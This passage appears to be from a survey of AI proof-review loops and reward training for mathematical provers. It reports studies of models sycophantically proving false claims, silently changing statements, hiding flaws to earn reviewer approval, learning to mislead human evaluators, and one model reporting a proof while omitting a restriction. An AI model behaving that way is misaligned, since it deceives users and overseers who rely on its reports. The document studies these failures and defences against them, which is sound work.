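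Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, give a theory of such damage in *autoformalization*, where a model translates an informal statement or argument into a formal language. In their revision loop, a formal checker tests whether the code is valid, and AI judges compare its meaning with the original. They call these imperfect tests *proxies* because they stand in for correctness, which nobody can measure directly. After each round, a rule decides whether the new version replaces the old one.

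A *fix* turns an incorrect version into a correct one, and a *break* does the reverse. Xu and colleagues prove that a break can happen only if some proxy has falsely rejected a correct version, since otherwise the loop would have stopped there. The revision must then introduce an error that gets through in one of three ways:

- No judge checks for that kind of change.
- The judges responsible for checking it miss the error.
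- The acceptance rule keeps the new version because the formal checker's result has improved, whatever the judges say about its meaning.

It follows that the share of problems that start correct and end incorrect can't exceed the share whose correct first draft some proxy rejected.

They also prove that adding a reviewer can increase the number of wrong answers a loop accepts. Suppose a loop returns an approved correct answer on 60% of problems and an approved wrong one on 10%. A new reviewer falsely rejects 5% of those correct answers and misses 40% of the wrong ones. If the sequence of drafts stays the same, the new rate of approved wrong answers is between 4% (0.4 × 10%) and 13% (10% + 0.05 × 60%). The possible 3-point increase comes from correct answers that the new reviewer rejects and the loop later replaces with wrong ones.

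#### What the human annotators found

Xu and colleagues tested the loop on two sets of mathematical statements in Lean and two sets of non-mathematical reasoning problems in Isabelle, another formal checker. Human annotators judged a sample from each set. The table gives percentages of the annotated problems.

| Dataset | Correct before and after revision | Fixed | Broken | Correct first draft rejected |
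|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofNet (university mathematics) | 52% → 60% | 8% | 0% | 16% |
| miniF2F (mostly competition mathematics) | 60% → 76% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| e-SNLI (inferences about everyday sentences) | 44% → 52% | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| ProntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | 100% → 100% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

On e-SNLI, revision broke one problem for every two it fixed. On ProntoQA, the proxies also rejected 24% of problems with correct first drafts, but revision broke none of them, so a false objection can lead to damage but doesn't always. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests samples of as few as 25 problems. If so, the 8% on e-SNLI is two problems, and the absence of breaks on the mathematical sets doesn't rule out a break rate of several per cent.

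The researchers also looked for individual losses of meaning in the wider results, apparently using an AI judge rather than the annotators. They found five on the mathematical sets, and in three of these the loop kept the damaging revision because it had improved the formal checker's result. The judges had flagged new problems in two of those three, but the acceptance rule put the checker first, so the warnings had no effect. The judges flagged no new problems in the other two of the five, or in any of the eight losses on e-SNLI.

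One of those e-SNLI breaks shows how a revision can hide a gap. A judge had objected to the chain of reasoning, so the model added a premise that the individual was human. The reasoning now worked, but the premise wasn't in the original text, and it was plausible enough that the judge comparing the statements let it through. A mathematical prover can hide a gap the same way by adding a harmless-looking hypothesis such as "let f be bounded".

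Among the revisions the loop kept across the four datasets, every new error in a statement's meaning came from a step meant to correct types, syntax or the chain of reasoning. A reviewer who rechecks only whether the prover has addressed the technical complaint would miss these errors.

These results concern translation, and provers may spoil ordinary prose proofs at a quite different rate. Still, the results qualify Dang and colleagues' view that a false rejection does little harm. That view holds only if the system keeps the earlier correct draft and can later identify it as the better one, which is difficult for a reviewer that has already rejected it.

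### Setting out to prove a false claim

A prover may also accept a false statement because it came from the user. Language models tend to do this, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured sycophancy in theorem proving. They collected problems from 2025 competitions and had an AI model use the solutions to turn them into false but plausible statements. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined these statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 504.

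One original problem is to find all functions f from the integers that are at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the integers that satisfy f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y), where c is a fixed positive integer. The only solution is the zero function. In the altered version, the model's task is to show that a nonzero solution exists.

GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, tried to prove false statements 29% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70% of the time. An AI judge classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of 250. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the rates are out of date, but two patterns in the results matter for review loops.

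Most of the models were more sycophantic on problems that were too hard for them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. In research, the prover often can't solve the problem, and nobody knows whether the statement is true.

The models also did worse when they appeared to have proposed the statement themselves. Petrov and colleagues asked a model for a new theorem, replaced its reply with one of their false statements, and asked it to prove "its" theorem. The rate of sycophantic proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. The setup is artificial, but a prover that breaks a theorem into lemmas spends much of its time proving statements that it proposed.

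Telling the models to check the problem before solving it helped a lot in some cases, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. However, the gains came mainly from answers where the model detected the mistake and proved the intended theorem without pointing out the change. This is better than a false proof, but in a review loop it would be statement drift. A user who needed the original statement for a later step might not realise that the prover had replaced it.

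#### Follow-ups in 2026

Expert comments in *QEDBENCH* (2026) give a university-level example of such a proof. OpenAI's o3-deep-research "proved" a false statement about polynomials by claiming that the polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain, which would mean that every ideal consists of the multiples of one polynomial. The polynomials without a constant term are a counterexample. They form an ideal that contains both x and y, so a single generator would have to divide both. Only nonzero constants divide both, and the ideal contains no nonzero constants.

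Another false statement concerned minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total edge weight. GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false but then "proved" a different false statement.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the evaluation platform MathArena, introduced a harder test called BrokenArXiv, with 87 false statements based on recent research papers. The paper reports that language models still frequently claim to prove false statements, even though GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs.

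*Euston* (2026) points out that a model that calls everything false gets a perfect score on a test made up only of false statements. *Euston* therefore uses matched pairs of true and false statements, on which such a model would do no better than chance. The same precaution makes sense for review loops, because a prover trained or told to be suspicious may resist false claims but may also abandon correct proofs as soon as a reviewer objects.

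### Fresh reviewers, escalation and records

Defenders of automated loops can point out that review does more good than harm in most of these experiments. Revision increased the number of correct formalizations on three of Xu and colleagues' four datasets and reduced it on none. Petrov and colleagues found that repeated self-checking lowered the sycophancy rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 55.6% to 43.1%. The defenders claim that a well-designed loop can keep these gains and avoid most of the failures by using fresh reviewers, recording disagreements and referring disputes to a person.

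Momus's results support using fresh reviewers, though they come from combining fresh context with the conjectures. But the 83% calculation applies directly to a loop that replaces its reviewer every round, because the new reviewer has no access to its predecessor's objections. A better arrangement might use one reviewer that retains the objections and follows them up, then require simultaneous approval from several fresh reviewers at the end. Three fresh reviewers that each had an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but copies of one model would do worse because their errors wouldn't be independent.

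*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI tools for economic theory, goes further and argues that verification should come from a source that the prover can't satisfy just by reaching agreement with it, such as the kernel of a proof checker. The kernel is the best available protection against false consensus about the steps of a proof. But Xu and colleagues' results show that the error can move into the statement being proved, where AI judges again have to find it.

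Escalation deals well with endless rejection, since the co-mathematician's alert to the user turns a potentially endless loop into a visible failure. But it does little about false consensus, because when all the reviewers approve, there is no dispute to escalate. Zheng and colleagues don't measure the effect of any of their safeguards, and they acknowledge that frequent disagreement between language models remains a problem.

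Records can help with both failures if a reviewer compares each revision with them. The clearest evidence that revision can hide problems comes from scientific papers rather than proofs. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI editor revise 390 AI-generated papers to remove defects such as repeated sentences and tables that no other section mentions. When the editor knew the definitions and locations of the defects, it sometimes removed them without improving the reasoning, for example by deleting a repeated sentence along with its four citations or by scattering pointless references to tables through the conclusion.

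Oh and colleagues had a second model compare every changed paragraph with the original manuscript, the experimental results and the code, and undo any change those sources didn't support. Without this review, 23% of revision rounds failed a check meant to preserve the paper's content, and with it none did. The unreviewed papers scored closer to human-written ones on the measured defects (a distance of 0.11 against 0.17), so anyone who looked only at the score would have chosen the damaged versions. For a proof, the records to compare against would be the original statement, the exact text of cited theorems and every objection a reviewer has raised.

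The number of rejections before an approval is also useful information. Suppose again that half of first drafts are correct, that the reviewer passes 95% of correct drafts and 30% of flawed ones, and that each revision repairs a flawed draft 20% of the time and never spoils a correct one. A proof accepted in the first round then has a 76% chance of being correct, compared with 47% for one accepted in the third round. An expert with time to check only a few passages should therefore start with those that the AI reviewers rejected repeatedly before approving.

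## What happens when the verdict trains the prover

In the loops described so far, a reviewer's comments change only the text the prover reads. Developers can also use the verdicts as reward in *reinforcement learning*. The prover writes several proofs for each problem, a reviewer scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the prover's parameters so that proofs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. False consensus can spoil a single proof even without training, but training could lead the prover to regularly use a trick that gets flawed proofs past the reviewer.

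Developers had long trained models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. That doesn't work for proofs, because many theorems have no numerical answer and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek published in November 2025, describes a way to reward the proof itself.

### Training the reviewer, then the prover

DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. DeepSeek then trained an AI reviewer to analyse a proof and predict the expert's score. The reviewer's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

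The AI reviewer can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. If an expert gives a proof 0 because of an error in step 3, the reviewer can invent an error in step 7 and also give the proof 0. Training could therefore teach it to make false objections. To prevent this, experts also scored the reviewer's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a second model, a *meta-reviewer*, to judge whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the reviewer's reward by the meta-reviewer's score. The reviewer's analyses improved from an average of 0.85 to 0.96 on the meta-reviewer's quality scores, and it predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Part of the improvement could be the reviewer learning to satisfy the meta-reviewer, since those scores also determined its reward.

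The prover comes next. DeepSeek found that a prover asked to write a proof and assess it in the same answer tended to call the proof correct even when the AI reviewer easily found flaws. The reward therefore covers both parts:

R = F · [0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m]

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The AI reviewer gives the proof the score s, the prover gives its own proof the score s′, and m is the quality of the prover's written assessment. If the format is right and the assessment earns full marks for quality, the rewards are:

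| AI reviewer's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that fails to find a proof gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. But its assessment of its own proof counts as accurate if it matches the AI reviewer's. If the reviewer misses an error and the prover also rates the proof correct, the prover gets the full reward.

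DeepSeek repeated the two stages several times, starting each new prover from the reviewer's parameters. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the reviewer needed new training examples. DeepSeek generated many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-reviewer check any reported problems. If the meta-reviewer confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. In the last two cycles, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no figures.

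### Results and successors

With up to 16 cycles of refinement per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Mathematical experts graded these proofs. DeepSeek's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is much weaker evidence, as are the curves showing that proofs improve with repeated refinement, because both rely on grades from the AI reviewer, which was part of the same training process.

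Other developers have adopted parts of the method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses DeepSeek's refinement loop with a much smaller model, and *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a reviewer with rewards from a meta-reviewer. This reviewer accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass it, and it outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out test.

The strongest openly documented successor seems to be NVIDIA's system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold, with official graders marking every proof. NVIDIA trained one version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on worked examples of proving, reviewing and refining, and another by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used DeepSeek's reward without the self-assessment term, so the reward depended only on the reviewer's score of the proof.

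During the contest, NVIDIA accepted a proof only if all 16 AI reviews gave it full marks. In a later test on 300 proofs, this rule passed 1.1% of the flawed ones and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. NVIDIA tolerates so many false rejections because a rejected proof can still be refined, whereas a false acceptance ends the search. A jury of three AI models from other companies labeled the proofs correct or flawed, so these rates may not account for errors that all the models overlook.

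One of the 25 proofs that passed relied on an invalid symmetry argument. A counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all 16 reviews had given it full marks, as did eight more by a third version of the model. At the IMO, the AI graders' estimate of the total was about two points too high because they were too generous on Problems 3 and 6, for which the official graders gave one point each. NVIDIA attributes this to a blind spot that the AI graders share.

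General models may already be better at these problems. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) finds that Claude Fable 5 solved all six 2026 IMO problems, though the report's own team graded the proofs. This doesn't show that DeepSeek's method is inferior, since the models differ in much more than their reward. The method can produce gold-medal proofs, but nobody has shown that it works as well on research problems, where errors are harder to label.

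### The 2024 experiments on persuasion

A reviewer's approval is only a proxy for correctness. If the reviewer sometimes passes flawed proofs, training can raise the reward by making proofs better or by making their flaws harder to see. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They used models that predicted human judgements to reward the answers, and rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, since the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, without knowing whether the model had produced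 it before or after this training.

| Task and source of reward | Flawed outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, people were more likely to accept the trained model's program than the original model's, even though it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original passed 58.3%.

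When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness as a control, correctness improved and false acceptances rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm. The evaluators had little time and the models are now old, so the percentages don't predict how often mathematicians would accept a flawed proof today.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use the same pressure to make solutions easier to check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they trained a small AI reviewer to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained a larger prover in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the reviewer, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that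 convinced it. The next reviewer was trained on both kinds of solution.

They also trained a prover for correctness alone. It became the most accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people with 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them. The helpful prover became more accurate, and its solutions stayed as easy to judge as before training. Its solutions were still less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*. People seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

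In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the reviewer's approval. In the early rounds, they could train it until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. After they retrained the reviewer on the resulting solutions, the prover generally took longer to fool it, but in the pilot data, people's ability to judge the solutions did not change significantly.

DeepSeek's prover reward is closer to this version than to the helpful prover's reward, because the training never directly checks whether a proof is correct. Correctness affects the reward only through the labels used to train the reviewer, so the method's safety depends on how accurate those labels are.

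### What later experiments changed

Later studies support the worry but show that the problem depends heavily on the reviewer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions. With a weak AI reviewer, the training reward rose sharply while scores from a stronger reference panel levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gains after peaking. With a reviewer that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the model kept improving. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) adds that models trained on reasoning tasks can satisfy a checker without doing the intended reasoning.

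*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of a reviewer's mistakes cause the damage. The models in the study explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. Because only 124,416 situations were possible, the researchers could calculate exactly which features of a request mattered.

One faulty reviewer checked only whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Irrelevant features never lowered the score, so the model learned to add them, and one explanation cited eight features when three would have been enough. The score from the faulty reviewer ended at 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised quality to an average of 0.871. The faulty reviewer did varying amounts of damage in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven.

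Other faults had different effects. Random mistakes weakened the training. A reviewer that checked only the final decision soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model with nothing to learn from. An AI judge did about as well as the exact score. So an imperfect reviewer doesn't necessarily teach the prover to persuade. A reviewer is dangerous when it gives too much credit for something the prover can easily do more of. A proof reviewer that never objects to irrelevant detail could have this weakness.

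These later experiments didn't use proofs, and they measured quality with AI panels, benchmarks or exact scores. They are good evidence that models exploit weak reviewers, but they don't show how often a trained prover would fool a mathematician.

### Defences

DeepSeek's self-assessment term sometimes gives the prover a higher expected reward for admitting a flaw. Suppose a proof is flawed and the AI reviewer has a 30% chance of giving it a 1 and otherwise gives it a 0. If the prover calls the proof correct, its expected reward is 0.30. If it admits the flaw, the expected reward is about 0.40 (0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.24). But if the prover hides the flaw well enough that the reviewer misses it 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.60 for calling the proof correct and about 0.55 for admitting the flaw. Admitting the flaw is the better choice only when the reviewer catches it more than half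 the time, and hiding it better raises the expected reward whether or not the prover admits it.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward without even this protection, which credits a model for claiming that something is derivable whether or not it is. NVIDIA's prover reached gold-medal level without the self-assessment term, but NVIDIA didn't report a comparison with the term included. The term may also have a benefit unrelated to honesty. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for checking its own answers made it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did.

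Retraining the reviewer as the prover changes also helps. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), freezing the reviewer lowered results on all five benchmarks, while updating it with the prover reduced its errors. But reliable labels for the new proofs are hard to get. If each of 64 automated checks has an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 99.9% of the time. But if all 64 miss the same kind of flaw, DeepSeek's procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next reviewer to pass proofs like it. The invalid symmetry argument that passed 24 of NVIDIA's reviews shows that many reviews can miss the same flaw.

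Expert audits can find these errors if the experts read a random sample of accepted proofs, not just the disputed ones. Developers should keep some of the audit results out of training, since a prover could learn to satisfy the auditors too. Comparing 100 accepted proofs from before training with 100 from after would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flawed share from 10% to 25%. If each research proof takes two days to check, the comparison would take 400 days of expert time, but it is quite feasible for competition problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses occasional checks against the true answer to correct the training itself. That could reduce the damage, but developers would still need separate audits to measure what remains.

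Some testing can happen before training starts. Arunkumar and colleagues gave their reviewers pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often each reviewer preferred the worse one. That count, whether the reviewer was too generous, and how often its scores hit the maximum in a short pilot run together predicted what kind of failure training would produce. A similar test for proofs could pair correct proofs with subtly damaged copies. The system in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) generates convincing flawed proofs and could supply the difficult cases.

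Where a formal version is feasible, Lean is a better source of reward than any of these reviewers, as long as the developer locks the formal statement before training so that the prover can't earn reward by proving a different one.

### Better proofs or better acceptance

A rising acceptance rate doesn't show whether training has improved the proofs. Even a rise in correctness leaves out part of the answer, as this invented example shows:

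| Out of 100 proofs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 60 |
| Correct and accepted | 38 | 57 |
| Flawed and accepted | 12 | 20 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are correct | 76% | 74% |

The prover has improved a great deal, but the reviewer now passes half of the flawed proofs instead of a fifth. A user who sees only accepted proofs has slightly less reason to trust them than before.

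A convincing test would give the original and trained provers the same new problems and the same computing budget. Experts would grade the proofs without a tight time limit and without knowing which prover had written each one. The developer would report how many proofs were correct and how many flawed ones the AI reviewer passed. To find out whether training also made the flaws harder for people to see, a second group of experts would review the flawed proofs under ordinary working conditions.

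DeepSeek and NVIDIA have published some of this evidence. The expert grades show that their trained provers write many correct proofs. DeepSeek also reports that when its prover did not fully solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real faults in its own proof. A model that had learned mainly to persuade would probably hide them. NVIDIA compared whole systems built from the original model and from the version trained by reinforcement learning, and the outside AI jury gave them totals of 162 and 180 out of 210, respectively. That suggests a real improvement, although the jury may share some of the training reviewer's blind spots. Neither company reports whether experts accept more of the flawed proofs after training than before.

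## How to tell a genuine correction from a superficial fix

The reviewer of the pointwise-limit draft objected that the choice of n depends on y, and gave the powers xⁿ as a counterexample. The prover could answer in at least four ways.

### Four revisions of one draft

The *firmer assertion* replaces the disputed sentence with a more definite one: "Since the functions converge at every point of [0,1], there is an n such that |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε/3 for every y." The earlier draft left unclear whether n could depend on y. The revision makes n the same for every y, but the claim is then false, because no single n works for the powers xⁿ.

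The *Dini citation* gives Dini's theorem as the reason. The theorem says that one n works for all y if continuous functions on a closed interval have a continuous limit and their values fall at every point as n grows, or rise at every point. A reviewer who looks up the theorem will find it. But the original claim doesn't assume that the values rise or fall, and the continuity of the limit is what the draft was supposed to prove. The powers xⁿ do fall at every point, so a reviewer who tests only that hypothesis on them will find nothing wrong.

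The *silent assumption* changes the first line of the proof to "Let fₙ converge to f, so that for every ε there is an N with |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all y." This is uniform convergence, as in the earlier Lean example, so every later step is valid. But the theorem is still stated for pointwise limits.

The *open correction* labels the claim false, gives xⁿ as a counterexample and states a new theorem: if continuous functions converge uniformly on [0,1], their limit is continuous. With uniform convergence, one n gives |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε/3 for every y, so the prover can choose n before y. Then δ doesn't depend on y either, and the rest of the draft's three-term argument is valid.

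The firmer assertion and the Dini citation are superficial fixes because the error is still there. The silent assumption is statement drift. Only the open correction is genuine, but it contains the same valid argument as the silent assumption, so a reviewer who checks only the steps would pass both.

### Lakatos on counterexamples

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos named several ways of answering a counterexample. The book is a dialogue in which a class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle is a counterexample, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

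In what Lakatos calls *monster-barring*, a defender of the formula redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube. In *exception-barring*, the defender restricts the formula to a safe class, such as convex polyhedra. In *lemma-incorporation*, the defender finds the step of the proof that fails. The proof in the dialogue removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, so the defender adds to the theorem the condition that a polyhedron can be flattened this way.

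The silent assumption is monster-barring, because it changes what "converge" means without telling the reader. The open correction is lemma-incorporation. None of the four revisions restricts the claim, but a prover could easily try it. The powers xⁿ converge uniformly to 0 on [0,1/2], so the prover might restrict the claim to that interval. This would avoid the known counterexample but leave its cause in place. The claim would still be false, because the functions (2x)ⁿ behave on [0,1/2] exactly as xⁿ does on [0,1].

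An appendix to Lakatos's book tells the history of this very theorem. Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a version for infinite series in 1821, although historians disagree about what he meant by convergence. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out an exception,

sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is continuous, but the sum approaches π/2 as x approaches π from below and equals 0 at π. Abel restricted himself to power series, for which the theorem holds, but that didn't explain what had gone wrong. In 1847 Philipp Seidel analysed the proof, found the hidden assumption and made it a condition of the theorem.

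Sometimes a counterexample refutes a step but not the theorem. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, give a small example from statistics. Their software, also called KAPPA, uses AI agents to translate the proofs in a paper into Lean and check them. One of its test papers defines

ρ = θ²σ²/(θ² + σ²)

and proves that ρ is at most the smaller of θ² and σ². On the way, the proof claims that ρ is at most half of the smaller one. With θ² = 1 and σ² = 3, ρ is 3/4, so this is false. But the lemma itself is true, because ρ equals θ² times a fraction below 1, and also σ² times a fraction below 1. The right repair here is to replace the step and keep the lemma. A prover that added a hypothesis would weaken a true result for no reason.

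A reviewer can tell whether a counterexample refutes the theorem or only a step in its proof by testing it on both. KAPPA records an error if the printed conclusion is false, and an argument gap if the justification fails but the conclusion may be true.

### Comparing the old and new statements

Before reading the revised proof, a reviewer should compare the hypotheses, quantifiers, domains and definitions in the old and new theorems. This takes minutes and reveals changes to the statement that checking the proof's steps would miss. To catch an assumption that the theorem doesn't state, the reviewer also has to compare the theorem with the first lines of its proof, where the assumption is introduced.

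KAPPA does part of this automatically. One agent translates the paper's statement into Lean, and another compares the translation with the paper before proving starts. The software then stores a *fingerprint*, a short code computed from the exact statement and its definitions. If a later agent alters the statement to make the proof easier, the fingerprint changes.

She and Wang also gave the same model Lean and a paper on comparing forecasts, but not KAPPA's procedure. The model reported proving a theorem about two parameters, p and q, but its code covered only p < q and left out p > q, which the paper treats as analogous. The model's summary didn't mention the restriction, and finding it required reading every file.

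Telling a model not to change the statement isn't enough. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 Lean problems built from textbook exercises, which often depend on definitions and assumptions elsewhere in the book. An AI model rewrote each exercise to stand alone, and an AI reviewer compared the result with the original. When the reviewer found a local fault, a repair step could correct only that fault. It could restore an assumption that the textbook supported, but not add an unsupported one, weaken or strengthen the claim, or replace the task with a similar but easier one. Every earlier version stayed unchanged so that the reviewer could always compare against the original.

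Of 211 statements repaired under these rules, the reviewer accepted 93, asked for another revision of 67 and held back 51. For 19 of the 51, the software couldn't interpret the reviewer's output, so those cases aren't evidence about the quality of the repair. The most common complaint among the 67 was *task drift*, a change in what the exercise requires, which the reviewer found in 47. The first review had already found drift in 118 of the 211, so some of the 47 are probably old faults that the repair failed to remove. Others may be new, but the figures don't distinguish old faults from new ones.

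These repairs were to problem statements, so repairs to proofs may go better or worse. The AI reviewer that found each fault also judged its repair, so it may have missed the same things twice. Even a perfect comparison would not catch the firmer assertion or the Dini citation, because neither changes the theorem.

### Tracing the new hypothesis

A revision that adds a hypothesis or an idea should use it at the point where the old argument failed. In the open correction, the prover uses uniform convergence exactly once, to choose n before y. Suppose the prover had instead added the hypothesis that every value fₙ(x) lies between −1 and 1. No step would use this hypothesis, and the counterexample xⁿ satisfies it, so the error would remain even though the hypothesis sounds like one an analysis theorem needs.

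In Lean, a program can list the hypotheses that a proof uses. KAPPA relies on this to decide which results a problem affects. In the test paper about ρ, a corollary cites the lemma with the faulty proof. KAPPA's trace showed that the corollary's proof never needs the lemma, so KAPPA verified the corollary without assuming the lemma. When a proof is written in ordinary prose, a reviewer can cross out the new hypothesis and look for the first sentence that no longer follows.

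Finding that a hypothesis does its job doesn't show that it is a reasonable one. The three-term argument needs less than uniform convergence. At a given x, it needs only this condition:

for every ε > 0 there is one n such that |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε for all y close enough to x.

A prover could make this condition the new hypothesis, and the proof would be correct, but the condition is equivalent to the conclusion. If f is continuous at x, choose n so that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε/3. Near x, both fₙ and f change by less than ε/3, so |fₙ(y) − f(y)| < ε there. The new hypothesis might therefore be of little help to someone trying to show that f is continuous. A reviewer should ask how anyone would verify it without already knowing the conclusion.

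### Running the counterexample again

A reviewer who has a counterexample can test the new argument most easily by working through it line by line with that example. If the repair is good, either the argument reaches a true conclusion for the example or a stated condition of the theorem excludes it.

| Revision | What happens with fₙ(x) = xⁿ |
|---|---|
| Firmer assertion | The promised n doesn't exist |
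| Dini citation | The cited theorem doesn't apply, because the limit jumps at x = 1 |
| Silent assumption | The powers fail the assumption in the proof, but the stated theorem still covers them |
| Open correction | The powers fail the stated hypothesis, so the theorem makes no claim about them |

The test separates all four revisions, but it would also pass the false claim restricted to [0,1/2]. A reviewer can reduce this risk by varying the example after every repair that excludes it, for instance by replacing xⁿ with (2x)ⁿ.

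Software developers have the same problem. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, observe that an AI coding agent can fix a failing example and still break the rule the example was meant to teach. In their method, a person approves the corrected behaviour together with the smallest general rule that the case supports. They compared three versions of a program: one built from all the past examples, one rebuilt from the revised rules, and one developed step by step under their method. All three passed the eight approved cases, so those cases couldn't distinguish them. On 21 cases the agent hadn't seen, they passed 14, 17 and 16 respectively. The experiment used one small model and one order of cases, so the differences on the unseen cases may be due to chance.

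Reviewers often find a gap in a proof without finding a counterexample. They can then test the revised argument on the simplest and most extreme cases the theorem allows, such as zero, one, the empty set, or an endpoint. A false result in any of these cases shows that the repair has failed, but the gap may still be open even if the argument works in all of them.

### Rechecking what depends on the change

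A correct repair can break a later part of the paper. Suppose the original paper goes on to argue that a trigonometric series has a continuous sum because it converges at every point. This follows from the claim that a pointwise limit of continuous functions is continuous, but no longer follows once that claim is openly corrected to require uniform convergence. For Abel's series, the conclusion is false. The author has to show that the series converges uniformly or find another argument.

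Rereading everything after each revision is safe but slow. KAPPA rereads less because a later result depends on what an earlier one states, not on its proof. It compares each revision with the previous version and re-audits any result whose statement, proof or definitions have changed. If a re-audited result keeps the same fingerprint, the results that cite it need only a mechanical check. If its statement has changed, KAPPA also re-audits the results that cite it, then looks at whatever depends on those. An old objection stays open until a new audit of the revised result closes it, even if the prover says it has fixed the problem.

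She and Wang tested this on three published statistics papers whose authors had later corrected them. They first gave KAPPA the uncorrected version of each paper, and it found the published error in every case. Then they gave it the authors' correction as a revision.

| Paper | Results changed by the correction | First check | Check of the revision | Cost compared with the first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
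| Comparing forecasts | 2 of 5 | 130 min, $36.36 | 83 min, $24.08 | 66% |
| Sums of heavy-tailed variables | 1 of 12 | 171 min, $65.24 | 54 min, $15.24 | 23% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method | 5 of 6 | 154 min, $36.37 | 88 min, $31.28 | 86% |

How much work a reviewer saves when rechecking a correction depends on how much the authors changed. The heavy-tailed paper used an inequality in the wrong direction in one step of an induction. The theorem was true, and the authors supplied a new step, so KAPPA redid that one theorem and rechecked a result that relied on it. In the forecasting paper, a bound was false, so the authors changed the statement. KAPPA had also found small gaps in two other proofs in that paper, and it kept both objections open because the correction left those proofs unchanged. A reviewer who checked only the announced correction would have closed the review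 with both gaps unresolved.

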